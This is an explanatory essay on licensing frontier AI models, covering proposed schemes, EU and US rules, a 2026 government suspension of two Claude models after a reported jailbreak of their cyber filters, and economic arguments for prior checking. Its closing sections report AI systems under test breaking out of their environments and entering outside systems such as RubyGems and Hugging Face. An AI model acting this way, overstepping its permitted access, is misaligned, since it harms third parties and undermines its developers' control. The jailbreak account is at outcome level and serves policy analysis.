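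### Five things a government could license

In an example from Smith (2024), *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, write that a government could license the company instead of the activity. They also point out that developers often use a model internally before they release it, and sometimes never release it.

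The two papers propose most of the requirements in this table. Those for internal use are an extrapolation.

| What needs the licence | What the applicant would have to show | What nobody knows yet |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Qualified staff, sound risk procedures, a system for reporting incidents | What the company will build |
| Computing facility | Secure buildings and hardware, protection against insiders | What its customers will train |
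| Training run | A risk assessment, protection against theft, a plan for tests | What the model will be able to do |
| Internal use | Test results, limits on what the model can reach, monitoring | How it behaves over months of real work |
| Release | Test results, outside scrutiny, safeguards against misuse, a plan for monitoring | What millions of users will discover |

A developer's licence would work roughly like a bank's. The company would show once that it was fit to do the work, and the regulator could revoke the licence if it broke the rules. The scheme would be cheap to run because there are few frontier developers. However, a well-managed company can still build a dangerous model.

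Licensing the facility has the advantage that thousands of specialised chips are hard to hide. But the owner of a data centre may know little about what its customers are training, and those customers can run the finished model elsewhere.

At the start of a training run, the model consists of random numbers and can do nothing useful, so the applicant can only describe its plans. Anderljung and colleagues would require the applicant to show that it can protect the model from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents, and has assessed the risks of the run. They also suggest testing for dangerous capabilities in the copies of the model that developers save during training. A regulator could go further and license the run in stages, letting the developer continue only if the latest copy passed.

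Governments already require approval for some other kinds of risky development. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone can test it, and most people who keep certain dangerous germs or toxins must register, pass a security assessment and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues use both examples to argue that research can be dangerous enough to regulate before there is a product.

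Internal use is the hardest of the five to define. A developer has to run a model to test it, and approval depends on those tests, so a licence could not be required for every use. The law would have to allow unlicensed testing in an isolated environment and require a licence for real work, such as writing the company's own software.

A release licence can rest on the most evidence, because the model exists and outsiders can examine it. It comes too late if someone has already stolen the model. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the decision should depend on the assessed risk:

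| Result of the assessment | Decision |
|---|---|
| Severe risk is extremely unlikely, even if users later enhance the model | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | Careful monitoring for perhaps 12 months, and limits on who may receive a copy |
| Severe risk in some uses, but others are safe | Release with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | No release |

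This is a judgement of residual risk like the one in the GDPR, except that the regulator would make the final decision instead of the organisation proposing the project.

Anderljung and colleagues also suggest counting a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it. A model that explains something already widely available in libraries adds little risk. Three years later, the US government and Anthropic argued over almost exactly this point.

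### How the idea of an AI licence developed

The first proposals came from lawyers worried about algorithmic decisions on credit, jobs and insurance, well before chatbots became a common concern. Andrew Tutt's 2017 article *An FDA for Algorithms* is named after the US agency that approves medicines. In 2019 the German government's Data Ethics Commission recommended licensing procedures or preliminary checks for algorithmic systems that could do appreciable harm.

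In *Licensure as Data Governance*, published by the Knight Institute in 2021, the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed licensing the large-scale collection and use of personal data. He argued that governments presume companies' data practices are legal and investigate only when they suspect something, and that the regulators responsible are overworked and underfunded. He wanted to reverse the presumption by requiring companies to certify, before they collected or used data on a large scale, that their practices met clear requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability.

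One of his examples is a program that predicted from writing samples, with 75 per cent accuracy, who would develop Alzheimer's disease. An insurer could use such a prediction to refuse cover to someone who might never find out why, and so would not know to complain. A licensing body could allow doctors to make the prediction but forbid insurers from making it.

Pasquale then developed the argument for AI with Gianclaudio Malgieri, a data protection scholar at Leiden. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) classify the GDPR as mainly an after-the-fact system. They credit the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, with requiring an assessment before certain high-risk systems go on sale. But they think that its list of such systems is too rigid, that the Act lacks a general principle of fairness, and that the public would not see the assessment results.

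Under their own proposal, the provider would submit a written justification and a public authority would decide whether the system could go on sale. The provider would have to prove that the system was fair, accurate and secure. The authority would publish at least a summary and reconsider the risks from time to time.

Malgieri and Pasquale's best argument concerns people who come to depend on a product. In early 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT and Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. Malgieri and Pasquale think the bans were justified, but they note that some users were distressed when the products disappeared. A regulator that acts late has to choose between leaving an unlawful product in use and taking it away from people who rely on it. Deciding before launch avoids this choice, because nobody relies on the product yet.

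The proposals are less clear about who does the checking. Both use "certify" for what the company does, although the 2023 version also requires a public authorisation. The difference between self-certification and public authorisation matters because, under self-certification, the French authority examined hardly any whistleblowing hotlines in advance.

To spare small companies, Malgieri and Pasquale suggest that some requirements might apply only once a system is used by, or affects, more than a million people. ChatGPT passed that number in Italy alone within months, so under this rule it would have launched without approval and needed it only after people had begun to depend on it. Malgieri and Pasquale seem aware of the problem, since they add that even a start-up can produce a very risky system and should get lighter duties rather than an exemption.

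They also answer a free-speech objection, which matters most in the United States. If running a model or analysing data is a form of expression, a licence looks like censorship. Pasquale compares the licence to a city's parade permit, which regulates the time and place of a march rather than its message. The comparison works better for a credit-scoring system than for a chatbot, because a chatbot's whole product is text.

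Pasquale and Malgieri mostly want to license uses of AI. For example, the police might get permission to use face recognition to find terrorists but not speeding drivers. A frontier model has no single use to approve, so Anderljung and colleagues (2023) concentrate instead on what a model can do, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, whatever its developer intends it for.

The paper is also more cautious than its reputation as a founding text for AI licensing might suggest. It presents licences as one option alongside voluntary certification and a supervisory authority that punishes breaches. It reserves them for the riskiest activities, where other approaches seem inadequate, and says that licensing the models of 2023 might have been excessive. It recommends that governments first develop safety standards and hire experts, and it warns that premature rules could lock in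 bad requirements or strengthen the largest companies. The warning about the largest companies deserves some weight because the contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although the paper states that contributors did not necessarily agree with all of it.

### Where today's rules fall between notification and licence

No general law in the United States or the EU yet requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, is closest to notification. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not approve models. New York's RAISE Act, signed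 in December 2025, is broadly similar and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

These state laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury reported on a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would create a federal AI framework and temporarily override certain state laws.

The EU's AI Act combines notification with a blocking power. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the threshold for "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand changes, restrict the model's availability, or have it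 withdrawn from the market.

The AI Act's notification system is a stronger version of the one that data protection authorities had before 2018. Its notifications are far fewer and concern models that the regulator already has reason to worry about, so someone is much more likely to read them. But the model can still be on sale while officials decide.

The US federal government chose voluntary consultation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury and two security agencies had 60 days to design the framework and a classified test of cyber capabilities that would determine which models the framework covers.

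Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", but the order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The law firm Alston & Bird reads this as continuing the administration's preference for working with industry rather than imposing mandates.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for stronger rules. In a June 2026 essay, he argued that the government should be able to block the deployment of a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a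 much stronger model to help build the next one. This would restrict internal use, which most of the other schemes barely address. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company would be shaping the rules to suit itself.

| Scheme | Closest type of control | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
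| California and New York laws | Publication and notification | The model comes out |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Notification with a blocking power | The model comes out |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary consultation | The model comes out |
| Amodei's plan of November 2026 | Compulsory testing with a blocking power | Work continues, in some cases after a wait |
| Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal | Licence | The system stays off the market |

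Opponents of licensing raise practical objections. Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that restrictions would leave the United States behind while criminals ignored them. He had used a less capable Claude model to attack a machine with ransomware, and he thinks governments should focus on making computers harder to attack. The free-market R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to track. That is a good objection to controlling models anyone can download, but it is weaker for models that run only on their developer's servers, because the developer can switch them off.

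### Eighteen days in June 2026

The US government imposed a licence requirement on two frontier models ten days after the president signed the order that disclaimed any such scheme. The disclaimer did not prevent this because it limits only what the order itself authorises, and the government used export law instead.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software weaknesses better than almost any human expert. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that would use it to protect their own systems. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with filters that block requests likely to help an attacker.

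*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable's filters (a jailbreak) and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

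On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Someone familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government set a deadline of 90 minutes and had given no earlier sign that it saw Fable as a threat. At 5.21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on the company needed a licence to let anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, use either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

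Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. They were offline by 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived and three days after the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the dispute a misunderstanding and objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company argued that no developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

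### Was using the model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China. This letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

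The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

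Whichever provision applied, the Commerce Department had to show that someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. When a user in Paris types a question and gets an answer, the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if someone "releases" the technology to them. The department's export bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has said that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

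Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough. The rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it.

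Other lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and exist to govern civilian products with military uses, such as frontier models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible, since some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. But he also pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think the law already covered it.

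Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the law protects Fable's output as informational material. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials said they feared that hostile actors could get past the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable.

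Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, reports that the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

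If those results are right, the jailbreak fails the test Anderljung and colleagues proposed, because it gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. The results come from the company that had most to gain from them, but the company named the models and the tasks, so others who saw the Amazon report could check them. A jailbreak that exposes something harmless might still be a sign that the filters would fail on something worse, and this may have worried the officials.

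The government's evidence is harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless CAISI tested the improved safeguards after the letter and came to a more favourable view, or the department was worried about something the safeguards did not address.

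At the same hearing, Kessler also admitted that this "is informed" letter had gone through no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences, but he said that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. The government could therefore impose the licence requirement with less scrutiny than it would normally give an application for a licence.

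### The dispute over motives

Anthropic and the administration had been in dispute for months. The Defense Department wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labelled it a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American business before. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated having thrown the company out. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

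There is also evidence of a genuine security concern. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The government had approved 111 organisations to use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when asked, but the episode had damaged trust.

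Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. He said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that officials had acted reluctantly after he refused (Fortune, 2026). The refusal is consistent with the 90-minute deadline, because a company can hardly retrain and test a safety filter in that time. The company's only real choice was whether to withdraw the model at once, on evidence it considered weak.

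Officials may have had both motives, and an outsider has little way to separate them. Officials who sincerely worried about cyberattacks may still have given less benefit of the doubt to a company they disliked. A public standard, written before the dispute, would have made it easier to see whether they were treating Anthropic differently.

### How the requirement ended

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods.

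The government made its first concession on 26 June. In a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Lutnick accepted that there were "appropriate safeguards" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access. Mythos was the version with fewer filters, so reopening it first makes more sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model than if it was worried about a gap in Fable's filters.

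On 30 June, after 18 days, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that a licence was "no longer required". Fable returned to users around the world the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement made things worse for some users who had done nothing wrong.

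The conditions went well beyond one jailbreak. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic also said it would give officials earlier access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and computing power for the government's own tests.

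The company had reasons to settle that had little to do with cybersecurity. It was preparing to go public, and Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors would have worried about a government that could switch off its products at will.

### What a planned licence might do differently

Some of the damage came from improvising with export law, which distinguishes between Americans and foreigners. That distinction has little to do with whether a safety filter works, and Anthropic had to shut out its American customers because it could not tell them apart from the rest. A law written for frontier models could require the same safeguards for every user. It could also define a complete application, set a deadline for a decision, require written reasons and allow an appeal. Anthropic had none of these, so it negotiated with officials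 instead of trying to meet a known standard.

The requirement was also unusual for a licence because Commerce imposed it after the launch, so in practice it worked as a recall. Customers who had built Fable into their software in its first three days had to replace it overnight, which is the kind of harm Malgieri and Pasquale hoped to avoid by requiring a decision before release. Under an ordinary release licence, those customers would only have had to wait for the product.

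However, planning would not have removed the underlying problem. Anthropic says that in the weeks before launch, the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. They found no method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. A licensing body with the same evidence might well have approved the model on 9 June, and Amazon's researchers would still have found their jailbreak. The regulator would then have had to decide whether to suspend the licence.

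A licensing law therefore needs a standard for withdrawing approval as well as for granting it. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a possible standard for withdrawal with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on at least the first of these. A regulator would want to set the thresholds itself, since the companies drafting the scale could have their own models recalled.

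The episode shows more clearly that a government can stop a frontier model quickly when the model runs on its developer's servers and the developer obeys. Fable was in public use for three days before the government intervened, compared with about four months for ChatGPT in Italy. The same letter would have achieved much less if Anthropic had let people download the model.

It also changed what "voluntary" means in the June executive order. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure. By then OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that this wasn't quite the process OpenAI considered optimal.

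This resembles the informal gate that Google and Meta faced in Ireland, except that the threat is now a licence requirement, which officials can impose on one company at a time by private letter. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected to this and wanted transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. But when a Republican member suggested looking harder at the bureau's policies, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

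## When is checking first better, and do frontier models fit?

The US government's action against Fable was too hurried to show whether checking models in advance is a good idea in general. Legal economists have a more systematic way to decide. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares two ways of controlling accident risks. Under liability, a company chooses its own precautions and pays for any harm it causes. Under safety regulation, an authority sets the precautions, whether or not anyone comes to harm.

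Shavell identified four factors that decide which works better:

| Factor | Liability works better if | Regulation works better if |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more than the authority | The authority knows more than the company |
| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed the company's assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can tell who harmed them | The harm is thinly spread, slow to appear or hard to trace |
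| Administrative cost | Harm is rare and there are many companies to supervise | There are few companies to supervise |

Shavell concluded that societies mostly choose sensibly between the two. In the working-paper version (Shavell, 1983), he wrote that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment, for example, ought to face direct constraints.

Shavell's comparison differs slightly from the choice between the GDPR and a licence, because the GDPR is itself a form of safety regulation under which an authority can fine a controller that has harmed nobody. But its fines, like damages, come after a company has acted, so they influence the company beforehand only if it understands the risk, expects to be caught and can pay.

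### A worked example

Suppose a company plans to launch an app that stores medical records. There is a 10 per cent chance of a leak, which would cause €50 million of harm. Encrypting the records would cost €2 million and cut the chance to 2 per cent. If the company has to pay for all the harm, its expected costs are:

Without encryption: 0.10 × €50 million = €5 million

With encryption: €2 million + 0.02 × €50 million = €3 million

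The company encrypts the records because this saves it €2 million, and nobody has to check the app first. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Cost without encryption | Cost with encryption | Does the company encrypt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €5 million | €3 million | Yes |
| The company has only €10 million | €1 million | €2.2 million | No |
| Victims have a 25 per cent chance of winning compensation | €1.25 million | €2.25 million | No |
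| The company wrongly puts the risk without encryption at 3 per cent | €1.5 million | €3 million | No |

Encryption lowers the chance of a leak by eight percentage points, so it pays for itself only if the company expects a leak to cost it at least €25 million. If the company is unlikely to have to pay compensation, a court could correct for this by awarding four times the damages. That would not work on a company with only €10 million, because it could not pay the larger sum either. If the company has misjudged the risk, an authority can help only if it estimates the risk better.

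Administrative cost limits how much checking is worthwhile. Encryption costs €2 million and prevents €4 million of expected harm, for a net gain of €2 million. Reviews that cost €1 million each are worthwhile only if they lead to encryption in more than half of the apps reviewed. But if a leak would cause €5 billion of harm, the net gain from encryption is €398 million, and reviews are worthwhile even if they change only about one app in 400.

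Prior checking at the EU institutions looked more like the first case, since the supervisor spent most of its time on routine staff files. Frontier models may be closer to the second. A developer worth €1 trillion could not pay for €10 trillion of harm, so the threat of liability would reflect at most a tenth of that harm. Victims of a cyberattack might also never learn which model the attackers used. Knowledge is the hardest of the four factors to judge here. Developers know their models much better than officials do, but even they may not know what a new model can do, and a government may know more about likely attackers.

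### Why a model is not a drug

The usual example of checking first is the approval of medicines. Carpenter (2024) calls this "approval regulation" and examines whether it would suit frontier models. Approval regulation combines a minimum set of experiments with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results.

A company developing a new pill gives it to volunteers, compares them with people who took something else, and sends the results to the regulator. Pharmacies then sell the same pill that was tested. Side effects mostly harm the person who takes the pill, so a trial can measure them. One company is responsible for the application.

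Carpenter thinks a simple copy of this system would be a poor fit for frontier AI. One difficulty is defining the product. It is unclear, for example, whether approving Claude Fable 5 should also have meant approving Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters. A developer can also give an approved model internet access or new tools, which may change its capabilities more than a small update to the model would.

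Deep uncertainty about harms is another. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when people cannot put reliable probabilities on what might happen. Suppose 3,000 volunteers take a pill and none has a serious reaction. Statisticians can then be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If an examiner gave a model 3,000 test requests and got the same result, it would be much less reassuring. If people sent the model 100 million requests a day, a failure rate just below 1 in 1,000 would mean almost 100,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but an attacker looks for unusual requests that get past the safeguards.

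AI may also harm people who don't use it. A person who takes a pill has usually agreed to the risk, but a company whose servers are attacked with the help of a model may never have used that model. A trial with willing users would miss this harm. Yet the harm is also a reason to check first, because the people at risk cannot protect themselves by refusing the product.

Finally, several organisations may share responsibility for an AI system. One may own the data centre, another may train the model, and a third may adapt it for customers. A licence for the organisation that trains the model would not necessarily cover what the one adapting it does.

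These objections apply to copying drug approval, not to every kind of licence. Carpenter concludes that better testing and lessons from other AI rules could help with some of these problems. A legislature might start with a narrow requirement, such as approval for models above a certain capability, and revise it as examiners learn what their tests miss.

### What scholars have taken from the GDPR

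Wolff, Lehr and Yoo (2024) used the GDPR more directly to predict how AI law will work. In *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking*, they compared the GDPR with the draft AI Act on the organisations covered, reliance on self-assessment, penalties, and the technical knowledge needed for enforcement. They expected self-assessment and technical complexity to cause the most trouble, and they considered the risks of AI broader and less certain than those of personal data.

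They also feared that alarm about ChatGPT would produce hasty, badly aimed laws that raised costs and slowed progress without reducing the risks. The history of the AI Act gave them some reason for this fear. In early 2023 Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, told Reuters that he did not expect it to cover generative AI in depth. By December the negotiators had agreed on special duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, although France, Germany and Italy had objected that the law was supposed to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

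If companies cannot assess AI risks reliably, an outside examiner becomes more valuable, but a legislature that writes a licensing law in a hurry may tell the examiner to look for the wrong things. Wolff and colleagues also thought that ChatGPT was hardly a sign of an existential threat. That was reasonable for the chatbot of the time, but it does not apply to models that can break into companies' systems.

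National authorities have applied the GDPR inconsistently, and in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, the Stanford law student Zhou (2025) expects similar problems with the parts of the AI Act that national regulators enforce. But the EU's AI Office has sole responsibility for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, so it should avoid many of the disputes between countries that slowed the GDPR's largest cases, although it can still run short of staff or face long appeals.

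### Data processing and frontier models compared

The GDPR is a useful precedent only to the extent that the two fields are alike:

| | Data processing | Frontier models | Effect on the case for checking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated parties | Millions | A handful of leading developers | Stronger |
| Harm | Often modest, sometimes permanent | Possibly enormous, and hard to reverse if copies spread | Stronger |
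| What an examiner can observe | Mostly a written plan | A working model before release, but only a plan before training | Stronger for release |
| Pace of change | A form could be out of date within a year | New versions within weeks or months | Weaker for a one-off approval |
| Jurisdiction | Follows the people whose data a company uses | Strongest where the developer and its computers are | Depends on the country |
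| Testing | Examiners mostly apply legal standards to a plan | Tests can find dangers but seldom rule them out | Weaker |

The clearest difference between data protection and frontier AI is the number of regulated parties. Data protection authorities could not examine what millions of controllers did, and Sweden's government thought that its licensing system mostly reached the conscientious ones. An AI regulator would have only a few major models per examiner each year. It already knows the names of the leading developers, so it would notice if one of them failed to apply.

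The harms from data processing and from frontier models differ more in size than in reversibility. A leaked medical file can't be recalled either, nor can a photograph in Clearview's database once customers have copied it. But a data protection authority that overlooks one bad project usually exposes a limited group of people to a limited harm. If a regulator approved a frontier model that then helped someone start an epidemic, the harm from that one mistake could outweigh the cost of every review the regulator had ever done.

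An examiner can also learn more from a finished model than officials could from a notification form. The Austrian officials who registered Street View could not tell from the form that the cars were recording wireless traffic. An examiner can give a model a dangerous task and see what it does, even if the developer never mentioned that it could do the task. This advantage disappears if the licence is for a training run, because there is not yet a finished model to test.

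Frontier models change quickly, which is a problem for both approaches. Approving a model in February gives little assurance about a more capable version in September, so a licence would need rules on which changes require another review. But the Irish inquiry into Google's location data took more than six years, and a developer could replace its model many times in that time. A regulator that acts afterwards therefore needs a way to stop a model quickly, whatever it later decides about a fine.

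Some governments have much more jurisdiction over frontier developers than others. The United States could enforce a training licence against a company in California, where officials can inspect the offices and courts can punish the directors. The EU can keep that company's products off its market but would find it much harder to stop training or internal use in California. Neither could do much about a developer based elsewhere that posted its model online for anyone to download.

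The best reason to doubt that frontier models suit prior checking is that regulators are still working out who should test them and how. The AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In its *Call for participants*, it asked experts about "embedded" evaluations, presumably ones by examiners who work inside the company. Weak tests make both approval and self-assessment less reliable. Checking first still has an advantage under uncertainty, because a regulator can refuse to approve a model until the developer provides better evidence.

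### Harm during testing

The danger does not always begin when a developer releases a model, as several incidents in 2026 showed. The comparison so far has mostly assumed that it does.

In May, AI systems that OpenAI was training got into RubyGems, a site where programmers share software. OpenAI said the systems had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. Even if they had no harmful goal, the people who ran RubyGems had to suspend new registrations for four days and remove more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026).

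The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, a research model meant only for internal use had the broadest confirmed role. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three outside organisations during tests. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the model had found information online and guessed login details that it believed were part of the exercise.

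A release licence would not have prevented any of this, because the harm came from the developers' own tests, which were the kind a licensing body would want to see before approving a model. A company would also not apply for a licence for a model it never intended to release.

A licence for training or internal use would cover these stages, but the regulator could still miss the open connection because, as with Street View, the people writing the application might not have known about it. Someone would have had to inspect the environment or try to get out of it, and then check again whenever engineers changed it. A licence could make such inspections a condition of testing, though an inspector with access to the environment could carry them out even if no licence were required.

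### Does the AI Act apply before release?

The EU's existing law may have the same gap. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) excludes models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out arguments for and against applying the Act to internal use and treats the question as open. The question also matters for ordinary products, since OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

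The European Commission told Soares that developers' duties for a model last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, was less sure. He pointed out that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market, and that experts have no consensus about models still in testing.

Other lawyers disagree about how much difference the exclusions make. The law firm Weil advises in *Are you a GPAI model provider* that the Act generally does not cover a general-purpose model that a company uses only internally, as long as no product or service depends on the model and its use does not affect people's rights. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house. A model that breaks into another company's servers could arguably affect the rights of people whose data are stored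 there, even if its developer meant only to test it.

Both readings of the Act cause problems. If it excludes testing, a developer can keep its most dangerous model inside the company and avoid the duties that apply to weaker models on sale. If it covers testing, a developer might run fewer risky tests to avoid a fine, and so learn less about its model. The Commission could reduce the second problem by punishing developers for poor containment rather than for discovering a dangerous ability.

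Reporting is uncertain as well. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, filed no formal report on RubyGems. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear how serious an incident has to be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the Hugging Face case reportable but warns that future cases may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that, in practice, companies decide how, when and what to report.

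The Commission has started to use its powers, though slowly. After they took effect on 2 August, it sent a first round of information requests to more than 30 AI providers. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The questions covered security, including whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot leave.

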